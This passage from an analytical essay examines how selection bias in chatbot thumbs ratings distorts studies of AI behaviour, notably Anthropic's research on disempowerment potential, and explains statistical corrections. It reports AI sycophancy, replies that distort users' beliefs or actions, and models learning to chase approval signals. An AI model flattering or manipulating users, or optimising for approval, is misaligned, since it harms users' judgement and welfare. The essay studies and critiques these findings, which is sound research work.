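The timing of the rise fits Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to these models. They note that it built up over several months, whereas a change caused only by a new model should appear as soon as people start using it. However, users can take months to switch models or discover a new use for one, so a new model could still cause a gradual rise. The researchers also suggest that a release could set off a loop in which a new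 model attracts different users, who rate different things and talk to Claude in different ways.

They also considered whether the topics had changed. The six domains with the most disempowerment potential, which include mental health and personal relationships, all grew as a share of ratings, while software development shrank. This shift alone can raise the overall rate, even if the rate within each domain stays the same. For example, if 20% of ratings in high-risk domains show disempowerment potential, compared with 1% elsewhere, the overall rate rises from 2.9% to 4.8% when high-risk domains grow from 10% to 20% of ratings.

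Rates also rose within the high-risk domains, which is the study's best evidence that the change in topics can't explain the whole trend. This doesn't rule out a change in who left ratings, though, because each domain includes very different people. "Mental Health & Psychology" could include both a psychology student revising for an exam and someone in a crisis, so the domain's rate would rise if fewer students left ratings.

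The growth in vulnerability is just as hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues doubt that users' lives got steadily worse over the year. They think people may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. If the first explanation is right, Claude did have more conversations with vulnerable people, but if the second is right, general traffic may not have changed.

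Figures on general use suggest that rating habits may have changed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, software still made up more than a third of Claude use in 2025, and The Decoder reports 35% for February 2026. If software's share of general use held roughly steady while its share of ratings fell, software users must have become less likely to rate, relative to everyone else. However, these reports define software use differently from the study of rated conversations, and the February figure also covers Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. A direct test would apply the same domain labels to rated and unrated Claude.ai conversations from the same months.

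### Fewer complaints about basic failures

One explanation from Sharma and colleagues is that as models improve, users may leave fewer ratings about basic failures, such as code that doesn't run, so everything else makes up a larger share of the ratings. This could happen without any change in Claude's personal conversations or the people having them.

Take 1,000 ratings, of which 50 are for conversations with disempowerment potential and 300 are about basic failures. The next model makes fewer mistakes, and ratings about failures fall to 100. The other ratings stay the same, including the 50:

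| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with disempowerment potential | 50 | 50 |
| Ratings about basic failures | 300 | 100 |
| Other ratings | 650 | 650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share with disempowerment potential | 5% | 6.25% |

The share rises by a quarter because the total is smaller. A company that saw only the percentages might conclude that its new model was manipulating more people, even though the only change was that the model wrote better code.

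Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. eWeek describes a shift in 2025 from debugging towards writing new code, which may mean that users had fewer errors to fix. The study also found that software made up a falling share of ratings, and suggests better models as a possible reason.

We can use the positivity rates to estimate how large the effect could be. If all 300 failure ratings in the example were thumbs-down and all the others thumbs-up, positivity would rise from 70% to 87.5%. The actual rate rose much less, from 81.5% in May 2025 to 83.6% in November. If the only change was that users left fewer thumbs-down about failures, the total number of ratings fell by about 2.5%, which would raise a 4% share with disempowerment potential to 4.1%.

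Over the full year, the same calculation would raise 4% to 4.4%. Positivity rose fastest between December 2024 and April 2025, before the main increase in disempowerment potential. Fewer complaints about failures could therefore explain a small part of the trend, but probably not the sharp rise after May.

This estimate assumes that the number of thumbs-up stayed constant. If satisfied programmers left along with frustrated ones, the total number of ratings could have fallen much further without affecting positivity. That is plausible, since Anthropic (2026) reports that coding work has been moving from Claude.ai to its API. When programmers switch, Claude.ai loses both their thumbs-up and their thumbs-down, and the remaining users who discuss their relationships make up a larger share of the ratings.

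Looking only at thumbs-up ratings would help separate these possibilities. In the example, complaints about failures are all thumbs-down, so losing 200 of them doesn't affect the share of thumbs-up ratings that show disempowerment potential. If that share also rose in the Claude data, a drop in complaints couldn't explain the rise. The departure of satisfied programmers still could explain it, so the check would work best within a single domain.

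### When a trend in ratings is informative

Sharma and colleagues say the absolute rates aren't comparable with general traffic, but "temporal trends within the Thumbs data remain informative". These trends are informative about general traffic only if k, the rating-rate ratio for conversations with disempowerment potential, stays roughly constant.

Imagine that the share of ratings with disempowerment potential doubled over the year from 2.5% to 5%. Suppose also that k was 3 at the end, close to the estimate for mild reality distortion. The share in general traffic would then be 1.7% at the end, but its starting point would depend on what k was a year earlier:

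| k at the start | k at the end | General traffic at the start | General traffic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.85% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3.5% | 1.7% |

The same ratings are therefore compatible with a problem that doubled, stayed the same or halved. Halving seems unlikely, because users would first have to be less willing to rate these conversations than others and then become three times as willing. A doubling of k is harder to rule out. The December sample of general traffic helps to narrow the estimate for the end of the period, but there is no equivalent sample for the beginning.

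k can change even if every user reacts to each kind of reply exactly as before. In the example about failures, say the 1,000 ratings came from 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 had disempowerment potential. Users rated 5% of those and about 0.96% of the rest, which makes k 5.2. After the model improved, they rated only 0.76% of the rest, because fewer of those conversations contained an annoying mistake. k rose to 6.6, although the share in general traffic stayed at 1%.

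To show that k was stable, Anthropic would need random samples of general traffic from at least two dates, graded by the same classifier and compared with ratings from the same dates. This is impossible for 2024 if the ordinary conversations are gone. From now on, Anthropic could grade a random sample each month and store only the totals, without keeping conversations for longer. Monthly counts of ratings and raters in each domain would also help show whether the raters had changed.

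Anthropic already uses random samples for other questions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 by keeping only one per user. Around 6% sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The study measured sycophancy rather than disempowerment potential, so its figures can't extend the earlier trend. But repeating it with the same classifier could show a trend in sycophancy that doesn't depend on which users choose to rate conversations.

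Even a confirmed rise in risky conversations across general traffic could come from a change in users rather than from Claude getting worse at handling personal conversations. PPC Land reports that personal use of Claude.ai grew from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users signed up. A shift of that size could raise the number of risky conversations even if Claude gave the same replies to the same requests. The increase would still matter for users' welfare, but it would call for a different response than a fault in a new model would.

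Sharma and colleagues call the trends "suggestive" in the study's appendix, but summaries of the study are worded less cautiously. In the plain-language summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they write that disempowerment potential "has increased over time", without mentioning that the evidence comes from ratings. Anthropic makes a similar statement near the top of its announcement, but explains further down that the increase could come from a change in who gives feedback. The data support the narrower claim that disempowerment potential became more common among the conversations users chose to rate.

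### Popular topics and disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users are drawn to conversations with disempowerment potential. For each of 20 domains, they compared the domain's share of all ratings in a month with the proportion of its rated conversations that had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They reasoned that if people like such conversations, a domain might become more popular as this proportion rises.

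Over about 14 months, the two figures were closely linked in many domains:

| Domain | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mental health and psychology | 0.92 |
| Professional and career development | 0.91 |
| Personal relationships | 0.83 |
| Creative writing and design | 0.47 |
| Business operations | −0.13 |
| Software development | −0.92 |
| Marketing and communications | −0.94 |

A correlation of 1 means that two figures rise and fall together in perfect proportion, and −1 means that one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises. Even correlations above 0.9 may show only that both figures followed a trend. Disempowerment potential was generally rising over these months, so any domain that steadily gained a larger share of ratings would tend to have a positive correlation, and any that lost share, like software, a negative one. The catch-all category "Other" had a correlation of 0.86, even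 though disempowering replies seem unlikely to have drawn people to it.

Here is an invented domain whose popularity and disempowerment rate both rise over five months:

| Month | Share of all ratings | Ratings with disempowerment potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 11% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 14% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18% |

The correlation between the levels is 0.94, but the correlation between the monthly changes is −1, because the domain's popularity grows fastest in the months when disempowerment potential grows slowest. If users were responding to disempowerment potential from month to month, the changes should move together. Comparing monthly changes in the Claude data would be a better test than comparing levels, though 14 months would still be a short series.

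"Popularity" here also means a topic's share of ratings, not how much people use Claude for it. When programmers leave fewer ratings, mental health's share rises even if the number of mental health conversations stays the same.

The researchers point out that the correlation could be positive even if users dislike disempowering replies everywhere. Suppose a new model gives more of them and drives some people away. Ratings about mental health fall from 100 to 90, while ratings about everything else fall from 900 to 600, so mental health's share of ratings grows from 10% to 13%. Its share and its disempowerment rate have risen together only because users in other domains disliked the change more.

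## Comparing approval across kinds of conversation

A higher positivity rate for one kind of conversation shows that users prefer it only under two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The first is that the higher rate comes from more satisfied users, and the second is that users who are happier with one kind of conversation would choose it over the other.

### Equal thumbs-up, unequal positivity rates

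Let u be the share of exchanges that users rate thumbs up, and d the share they rate thumbs down. The positivity rate is u / (u + d), so it depends on both. Take two types of conversation:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up (u) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Thumbs down (d) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| No rating | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Positivity rate | 67% | 83% |

Users click thumbs up equally often on both types. B's positivity rate is about 17 points higher only because B gets fewer thumbs-down. B may disappoint fewer people, or the people it disappoints may be less inclined to click thumbs down.

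Suppose that satisfied users only ever click thumbs up and dissatisfied users only ever click thumbs down. Let s be the share of exchanges that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks. Then u is s × a and d is (1 − s) × b, which gives:

**u / d = s / (1 − s) × a / b**

The left side is the number of thumbs-up per thumbs-down, which is 2 for A and 5 for B. The right side is the number of satisfied users per dissatisfied user, multiplied by how readily satisfied users click compared with dissatisfied ones. A researcher who has only the ratings knows the product but neither of the two factors. If A satisfies 80% of its users, B's clicks fit all of these cases:

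| | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Type B, if it satisfies more people | 92% | 1.09% | 2.5% |
| Type B, if it satisfies as many | 80% | 1.25% | 1.0% |
| Type B, if it satisfies fewer | 60% | 1.67% | 0.5% |

In the last case, B satisfies far fewer people than A but has a higher positivity rate. This could happen if A is coding, where people annoyed by a crash give a thumbs-down, and B is life advice, where disappointed users leave without rating.

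A company knows how many exchanges went unrated, so it can do better by reporting u and d separately. In the example, this would show that B received no extra thumbs-up, but a and b would still be unknown. The Claude Thumbs data contain only rated conversations, so they can be used to calculate a positivity rate, but not u or d.

### The same request answered in two ways

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction wouldn't show what users prefer when it is compared across kinds of conversation. A preference is a choice between two replies to the same request, and people who ask for code want something different from people who ask for advice about a divorce. Even if the second group were more satisfied, programmers would still want working code.

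This matters most when the "kind" of conversation is meant to describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as flattery, but is also more common with some subjects than others. Here are 2,000 invented ratings:

| | Coding | Personal matters | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 75% of 800 | 90% of 200 | 78% |
| Flattering replies | 70% of 200 | 85% of 800 | 82% |

Within each subject, flattering replies have a positivity rate five points lower than plain ones. Across all subjects combined, their rate is four points higher, because most flattering replies are about personal matters, where users rate all replies more positively. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing flattering and plain replies within each subject avoids it, as long as the requests within a subject are similar enough.

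### Microsoft's two samples of Copilot conversations

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues studied which work activities people in the United States used Microsoft's Bing Copilot for between January and September 2024. They took a uniform random sample of about 100,000 conversations from general traffic, and a second sample of 100,000 from conversations in which the user left at least one thumbs rating.

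The researchers did most of their analysis on the first sample because they expected strong selection bias in the second, rated sample, both in who gave ratings and in which tasks they rated. They used the rated sample only to see which activities users thought had gone well. If it contains too many coding conversations, that can't distort the estimate of how much people use Copilot for coding.

GPT-4o sorted the conversations using 332 work activities, such as "Edit written materials or documents", from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. For each conversation, it identified the activities that matched the user's goal (about three on average) and those that matched the AI's own actions (about six). On a test set of 100 conversations, its agreement with human labellers was moderate (a kappa of about 0.40), not far below the humans' agreement with one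 another (0.51). Wrong labels would tend to make activities look more alike than they are.

Tomlinson and colleagues then calculated a positivity rate for each activity that appeared in at least 1% of the rated conversations. The 15 activities with the highest rates included:

- six about researching health, culture, law, policy or society
- four about evaluating or buying goods and services
- two about writing and editing

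Among the 15 with the lowest rates, five were about visual design and five about data analysis.

The two-sample design doesn't make approval rates for different tasks comparable. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that people who do some tasks may be more critical than people who do others. If graphic designers are harder to please than shoppers, design tasks will get lower approval than shopping tasks even when Copilot does both equally well.

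The researchers therefore added a measure that didn't depend on users clicking. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and judged whether the AI had completed the user's task, counting partial completion as a failure. The results were similar to the ratings, with writing near the top and visual design and data analysis near the bottom. Unlike in the ratings, seven activities involving explaining, advising or training were among the highest. Across activities, the completion rate in the uniform sample and the positivity rate in the rated sample had a correlation above 0.75, weighted by how common each activity was.

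The researchers also compared each activity's completion rate in the two samples and found the rates consistent. This suggests that users' choices about which conversations to rate did not greatly change which activities looked successful. It doesn't show that dissatisfied users were equally willing to leave a rating in every activity.

The choice of measure affected the study's main result, a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation. The score measures success by completion rate, not thumbs ratings. Including completion had little effect on the overall ranking of occupations, but it lowered the rank of artists substantially. Graphic designers and special effects artists were in the top 3% when occupations were ranked only by how often their activities appeared in Copilot conversations. They fell to the middle once the score included completion and how much of each activity Copilot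 could help with.

### What the correlation can and cannot validate

A correlation above 0.75 means that activities with high completion rates usually had high positivity rates too. The two measures share at least 56% of their variation (the correlation squared). That is good evidence that both reflect real differences between activities, but it doesn't show that either rate is accurate. If positivity were exactly 30 points below completion in every activity, the correlation would be 1. So a positivity rate of 80% is no reason to think that Copilot completed 80% of the tasks.

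Nor does agreement across activities mean that single ratings are reliable. Imagine an activity in which Copilot completes 60% of tasks and 60% of ratings are thumbs-up. The ratings could still have nothing to do with whether a given task was completed:

| 100 rated conversations | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 36 | 24 |
| Task not completed | 24 | 16 |

If users gave a thumbs-up to 60% of completed tasks and 60% of the others in one activity, 90% of both in another, and so on through the list, the correlation across activities would be perfect. Yet a particular user's thumbs-up would not help a researcher judge whether that user's task was completed. Real ratings are unlikely to be this uninformative. BlenderBot's users, for instance, disliked bad replies far more often than good ones. But a correlation between averages can't show how informative individual ratings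 are.

The completion classifier is unreliable on single conversations. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a later test on WildChat conversations, in which the classifier agreed poorly with two human judges (kappas of 0.29 and 0.12). The humans agreed with each other about as poorly (0.25), so part of the problem is that success is hard to judge from a transcript.

Kappas this low can occur even when raw agreement is high, if most answers are the same. If the classifier and a human each called 89% of tasks complete, a typical rate in the Copilot data, they would agree 80% of the time by chance. With a kappa of 0.29 they would agree about 86% of the time, and with 0.12 about 83%. Averaging over thousands of conversations cancels much of this error, so even such an unreliable classifier can produce a strong correlation across activities.

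Averaging doesn't remove errors that the classifier and the users have in common. GPT-4o-mini's input was the whole conversation, including any thanks or complaints, so some of its classifications probably reflect the same reactions that led users to click. Both may also miss the same faults. It's easy to see when a picture has the wrong number of people in it, but neither a patient nor a small model will reliably detect an invented fact about a drug. Research into health and law was among the activities users liked most, but they might have rated it lower if its errors had been as easy to see.

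### Satisfaction in ChatGPT users' next messages

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, inferred approval from what users typed next. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 then labelled the interaction good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message, if there was one. Chatterji and colleagues published the instructions for the labels produced by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that did most of the study's other labelling, but not for this one.

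They report the results as the number of good interactions per bad one. This is the same kind of ratio as u / d, so it converts directly into a positivity rate:

| Messages | Good interactions per bad one | Equivalent positivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, late 2024 | About 3 | 75% |
| All, July 2025 | More than 4 | More than 80% |
| Self-expression | More than 7 | More than 87% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
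| Multimedia, such as making images | 1.7 | 63% |

The ratio leaves out the unknowns, so it has the same weakness as a positivity rate, which leaves out unrated replies. Self-expression covers chitchat, role-play and talk about relationships, in which people already put their feelings into words. A programmer whose code works may just stop typing, which would lower the score for technical help even if programmers were as content as people in those other conversations.

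Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with users' thumbs ratings. They had sorted messages by intent into "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (wanting ChatGPT to produce something) and "expressing" (neither). Asking messages scored higher on both measures, and the classifier scored them substantially higher than either of the other two types.

Agreement between a user's clicks and their next message is weaker support than it may seem, because both depend on the user volunteering a reaction. If people who ask questions are generally more appreciative than people who want a report written, they will type more thanks and click thumbs-up more often, even if ChatGPT is equally good at both jobs. Users may also take longer to find fault with an answer than with a draft they have to send that afternoon.

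The classifier's results also depend on how the researchers categorise the messages. Self-expression scores highest among topics, but the overlapping category "expressing" does not score highest among intents, possibly because it includes remarks such as complaints made during other kinds of task. Only the topic results therefore support the claim that people are happiest when they are just talking to ChatGPT.

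Human readers also had trouble with the labels. According to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, and the kappa between human readers judging interaction quality was 0.13. Agreement that low provides hardly any human standard for evaluating the classifier.

The overall rise from about three to more than four good interactions per bad one may come partly from a change in what people used ChatGPT for. Asking and doing each made up about 46% of messages in July 2024. By late June 2025, asking had grown to 51.6% and doing had shrunk to 34.6%. Since asking scored higher, this shift would have raised the overall ratio somewhat even if ChatGPT had not improved.

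Where the Copilot and ChatGPT studies overlap, their results support each other. Visual work did badly on Copilot's thumbs ratings and completion rate, and in ChatGPT users' follow-up messages. Demanding graphic designers are unlikely to explain all three results, so image tools probably did disappoint people in 2024 and early 2025. Both studies predate much better image models, so the finding may no longer apply.

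### Approval of conversations with disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues used positivity rates to ask whether users like conversations with disempowerment potential. In the Claude Thumbs data, they compared the rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential, and for "actualized" cases, with the 79.8% baseline for all rated conversations.

| Rated conversations | Positivity compared with the 79.8% baseline |
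|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Higher |
| Value judgment distortion potential | Higher |
| Action distortion potential | Higher |
| Actualized reality distortion | Higher |
| Actualized value judgment distortion | Substantially lower |
| Actualized action distortion | Substantially lower |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that users rate conversations with disempowerment potential favourably, at least in the short term. They acknowledge that the ratings apply to whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply at the same point. But they argue that if users noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, the ratings should still show it.

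The ratings are evidence that most raters didn't resent these replies, but they don't show that users preferred them to better ones. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is a narcissist, and gives a thumbs-up to a confident yes, might also have given one to a thoughtful conversation about what was going wrong.

The researchers considered adjusting for domain, but the pattern was consistent across all domains, so they published only the combined figures. This consistency matters because the baseline includes a lot of software work, which users may judge more harshly than personal advice. If conversations with disempowerment potential scored above the others in every domain, differences between domains can't explain the result. Each domain still includes very different people, though, and those who confide in Claude may rate more generously than those who want a journal article summarised.

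Timing may account for a little of the gap. Both positivity and disempowerment potential rose over the year, so conversations with disempowerment potential came disproportionately from months when users gave more thumbs-up overall. If such conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month, their positivity rate would be 80.7%, or 0.9 points above the baseline. If they were three times as common, it would be 81.2%. Timing alone could therefore produce a gap of about a point, but not a large one. Comparing each conversation with others from the same month would remove the effect.

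### When the label depends on the user's reaction

A more serious problem is that the classifiers relied on some of the same user reactions that lead people to rate a conversation. In the first screening, Claude Haiku 4.5 counted correcting errors, asking questions and pushing back as healthy signs, and a lack of pushback or gratitude out of proportion to the help given as warning signs. Users who push back are presumably more likely to give a thumbs-down, and very grateful users a thumbs-up. The conversations flagged by the screening may therefore have had a higher positivity rate from the start.

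This bias shouldn't be overstated, because Haiku was told to let through anything doubtful, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the grading. But the scales for value judgments and actions also depend on how far the user defers to Claude, and people who trust Claude defer to it more and probably give it more thumbs-up. The grades for reality distortion depend mainly on what Claude wrote, so the higher positivity of those conversations is the most informative of the three results.

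The signs of actualized distortion are even more closely tied to approval. Opus 4.5 could count an action as distorted only if the user regretted it and attributed it to Claude's influence. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Such users are unlikely to click thumbs up, so a low positivity rate is almost guaranteed. The result for actualized value judgments is probably also based on very few cases, since the researchers found none in 1.5 million conversations from general traffic.

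With actualized reality distortion, the bias instead raises the approval rate. Users showed that they had adopted a false belief by writing things like "you've opened my eyes" or by thanking Claude for saving the day. Sharma and colleagues take the high positivity of these conversations as a sign that people can be misled without realising it. That is plausible, but a classifier that relies on such messages will select people who give good ratings and miss anyone who was misled but didn't say so.

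The low ratings users gave after feeling regret show that thumbs ratings reflect harm users have already recognised, though not regret that comes later.

Researchers could reduce the overlap by having a classifier grade only Claude's replies, without seeing the user messages that followed. They could also limit the comparison to conversations that passed the screen, comparing those with disempowerment potential to those without, so that coding sessions no longer set the baseline.

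### Whether training on approval would reward disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues warn that their result "could create problematic incentives" if companies train models on such ratings. Training would favour a disempowering reply only if it earned more thumbs-up than another reply to the same request would have. If people who ask about relationships rate generously however Claude answers, their ratings would not favour worse answers.

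Training doesn't always separate thumbs-up that a response caused from those the user would have given anyway. A model trained on Meta AI users' heart reactions learned to say goodbye. Similarly, a model could learn that decisive moral verdicts go with thumbs-up, even if the users who asked for them would have clicked regardless of the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* focused on negative feedback when trying to improve a model, because the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average.

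To test the incentive more directly, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which scores replies as a stand-in for human judgement and can supply the reward signal in training. The one they tested was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test had several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for disempowerment, such as a user asking what to do or wanting a dubious claim confirmed.
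2. Claude Haiku 4.5, under instructions to validate users and give them firm orders, answered each conversation ten times.
3. The researchers kept 360 conversations, choosing those most likely to draw disempowering replies.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, wrote 32 new replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each one supported disempowerment.
5. The preference model picked its favourite from a random group of the replies, and the researchers increased the size of the group from 1 up to 32.

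The last step is called best-of-N sampling. A larger group gives the preference model more replies to choose from, so its scoring has a stronger effect on the result. Suppose 40% of the replies to some prompt are disempowering. If the model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will pick a disempowering reply 40% of the time, whatever the size of the group. With groups of four, a model that always scores disempowering replies lower will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens about 3% of the time (0.4⁴). A model that always scores them higher will pick one whenever the group contains any, which happens about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

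Sharma and colleagues compared the real preference model with two artificial scorers, one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them. When the real model chose from larger groups of replies, the share of disempowering replies among its choices stayed close to the starting rate.

Unlike the thumbs ratings, this test compares replies to the same request, so differences in users or subjects can't affect the result. The result is also less alarming, as Sharma and colleagues note that the preference model didn't strongly favour disempowerment, contrary to what the raw ratings would suggest. They are still concerned because the model didn't reliably discourage it either.

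One example shows why a neutral result is hard to interpret. A user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders them to eat at once, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. Opus had classed the first as supporting disempowerment, yet many people would think it better for someone tired and hungry who had asked to be told what to do. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers say that deference isn't inherently a problem.

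If the test mixes harmless bossiness with endorsement of delusions, the preference model could score the first higher and the second lower, yet look neutral on average over the 360 prompts. The grading was also noisy: the researchers found replies that got different labels for no apparent reason, and others with identical advice that differed only in a phrase such as "but you know best". They suspect that the true effect is smaller than they measured. Random labelling errors, however, would make the measured effect too small, because they make any scorer look more neutral than it is.

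Training the preference model for honesty and harmlessness may also have cancelled out a taste for being agreed with that users do have, in which case the thumbs ratings and the test could both be accurate. Alternatively, users may have no such taste, and the extra thumbs-up may have come from the kinds of people and requests involved.

Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving users who ask for personal advice either a directive reply or one that leaves the decision to them, then comparing the ratings. Random assignment would make the users and requests similar in both groups. The company should still report u and d separately, because users who dislike being told what to do may give directive replies a thumbs-down but leave the other replies unrated.

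## Correcting for who rates

A researcher whose data covers only rated conversations can either make assumptions about the unrated ones or collect data on them. Weak assumptions leave a wide range of possible answers, and a single figure based on strong assumptions is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Bounds

Suppose users rate 0.6% of replies, as the developers at Google did, and 80% of those ratings are thumbs-up. Thumbs-up replies then make up 0.48% of all replies, and the company doesn't know what users thought of the 99.4% they left unrated. Overall approval could be anywhere from about 0.5%, if users disliked every unrated reply, to about 99.9%, if they liked them all.

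This calculation assumes only that a click reflects the user's opinion. The range is as wide as the unrated share, so more ratings narrow it only if they cover a larger share of replies. Even in the rheumatology trial, where users rated 42.5% of replies and liked 92.9% of those, they could have approved of anywhere from 39% to 97% of all replies.

Bounds this wide rarely settle a question, but they show how much any more precise figure depends on assumptions about users who don't rate. Sometimes a modest assumption narrows the bounds a lot. If a classifier flags a fault in 5% of rated conversations, and users are at least as likely to rate a conversation with the fault as one without it, then the fault affects at most 5% of all conversations. That assumption would be reasonable for code that crashes, but not for flattery, or for failures so bad that people leave without rating.

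### Trying different values of k

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different values of the unknown quantity, here the rating-rate ratio k. If q is the flagged share of the rated sample, rearranging the over-representation formula gives:

**Flagged share of general traffic = q / (q + k(1 − q))**

With 5% of the rated sample flagged, the results are:

| k | Flagged share of general traffic |
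|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

The highest estimate is about 18 times the lowest, but some decisions can be made without a narrower range. A company that investigates any fault affecting more than 0.1% of conversations should investigate this one whichever row is right, because the share falls below 0.1% only if k is above 50.

The same method can test a trend. If the flagged share of rated conversations rises from 4% to 5%, the ratio of flagged to other conversations goes from 1 in 24 to 1 in 19. A 26% increase in k (24 / 19 = 1.26) would explain the whole rise, with no change in general traffic. For a rise from 4% to 8%, k would have to more than double. A change in k is therefore a more plausible explanation for small trends in rated data than for large ones.

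Choosing a believable range for k is difficult. BlenderBot's value of about 2 is a poor guide to subtle errors in a current model, so researchers studying such errors should publish results for a range that includes values below 1.

### Weighting by the chance of a rating

If a company knows that users rate some kinds of conversation more than others, it can give the under-rated kinds more weight. In inverse-probability weighting, each rated conversation counts as one divided by its chance of getting a rating. A conversation of a kind that users rate 1% of the time stands for 100 conversations, and one of a kind they rate 4% of the time stands for 25. The estimate is:

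**Flagged share = Σ(y / π) / Σ(1 / π)**

Both sums run over the rated conversations. For each conversation, y is 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 otherwise, and π is its chance of getting a rating.

Take 10,000 conversations, of which 9,000 are technical and 1,000 personal:

| | Technical | Personal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged conversations | 90 (1%) | 100 (10%) | 190 (1.9%) |
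| Rated conversations | 90 (1%) | 40 (4%) | 130 |
| Rated and flagged, on average | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 (3.8% of rated) |
| Weight of each rated conversation | 100 | 25 | |
| Flagged conversations after weighting | 90 | 100 | 190 (1.9%) |

The flagged share is twice as high among rated conversations as among all conversations, because personal conversations make up 10% of traffic but 31% of ratings. Weighting by topic restores the true share of 1.9%. To calculate the weights, the company must know the total number of conversations on each topic, including unrated ones.

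Weighting makes estimates less stable. In the example, each technical rating counts as 100 conversations, so flagging one more of the 90 technical conversations would raise the estimate by one percentage point. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, describe this as the trade-off for removing the bias. They suggest that setting very small probabilities a little too high, which limits the largest weights, can be worthwhile if the estimate gains more in stability than it loses in accuracy.

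The bigger weakness is that factors other than topic may affect who rates. Suppose users rate 8% of the flagged personal conversations, while the total number of personal ratings stays at 40. Those 40 now include 8 flagged conversations instead of 4. The flagged share of the rated sample rises to 6.8%, and weighting by topic lowers it only to 2.9%, which is still one percentage point too high. Each flagged personal conversation had an 8% chance of being rated, but those that were rated get the weight for a 4% chance, so they count for twice as much as they should.

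The researcher could not detect this error from the ratings. Users would also leave 8 flagged ratings out of 40 if 20% of personal conversations were flagged and users were no more likely to rate those than the others, and 2.9% would then be correct.

Weighting can even make an estimate worse. If users rated only 1% of the flagged personal conversations, again with 40 personal ratings in total, the flagged share in the rated sample would be 1.5%. Weighting by topic would lower that to 1.2%, further from the true 1.9%, because the two biases partly cancel out and weighting removes only one of them.

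### When ratings are missing not at random

Researchers who build recommendation systems for films and music have long studied this problem, because people choose which films and songs to rate. They call ratings "missing at random" if the chance of a rating depends only on things the researcher has recorded, such as the topic. If the chance also depends on the missing value itself, such as whether the user liked the song, the ratings are "missing not at random". In the example above, weighting works if the ratings are missing at random once the topic is known, but it fails if users are more likely to rate flagged conversations than others on the same topic.

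Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured the effect at LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service where listeners could rate songs from one to five. In 2006 the researchers asked volunteers to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. They compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same people had given in normal use. Ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the random songs.

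Using 400 of the volunteers, they then worked out how the chance of a rating depended on the listener's opinion. For each score, they divided how often it appeared in normal use, as a share of all possible pairings of a listener and a song, by its share of the random-song ratings:

| Listener's score for the song | Chance of a rating in normal use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
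| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Listeners were 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five points as one they would give a single point. When the researchers built these probabilities into a model that predicted ratings, its average error on random songs fell from 1.21 points to 0.71. A version that adjusted the probabilities itself while learning from ordinary ratings improved much less. The 4,000 or so ratings of random songs therefore provided information that the model could not get from roughly 218,000 ordinary ratings.

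The figures don't carry over to chatbots. When surveyed, 78% of listeners said they rated songs they hated "very often", yet the calculated chance of a one-point song being rated was tiny. The most likely reason is that LaunchCast let people adjust their station to their taste, so they seldom heard songs they hated. Chatbot users, however, usually see the bad replies they receive. The study also randomised only the songs. The listeners had volunteered by clicking a link, and the main analysis included only those who had already rated at least ten of the songs.

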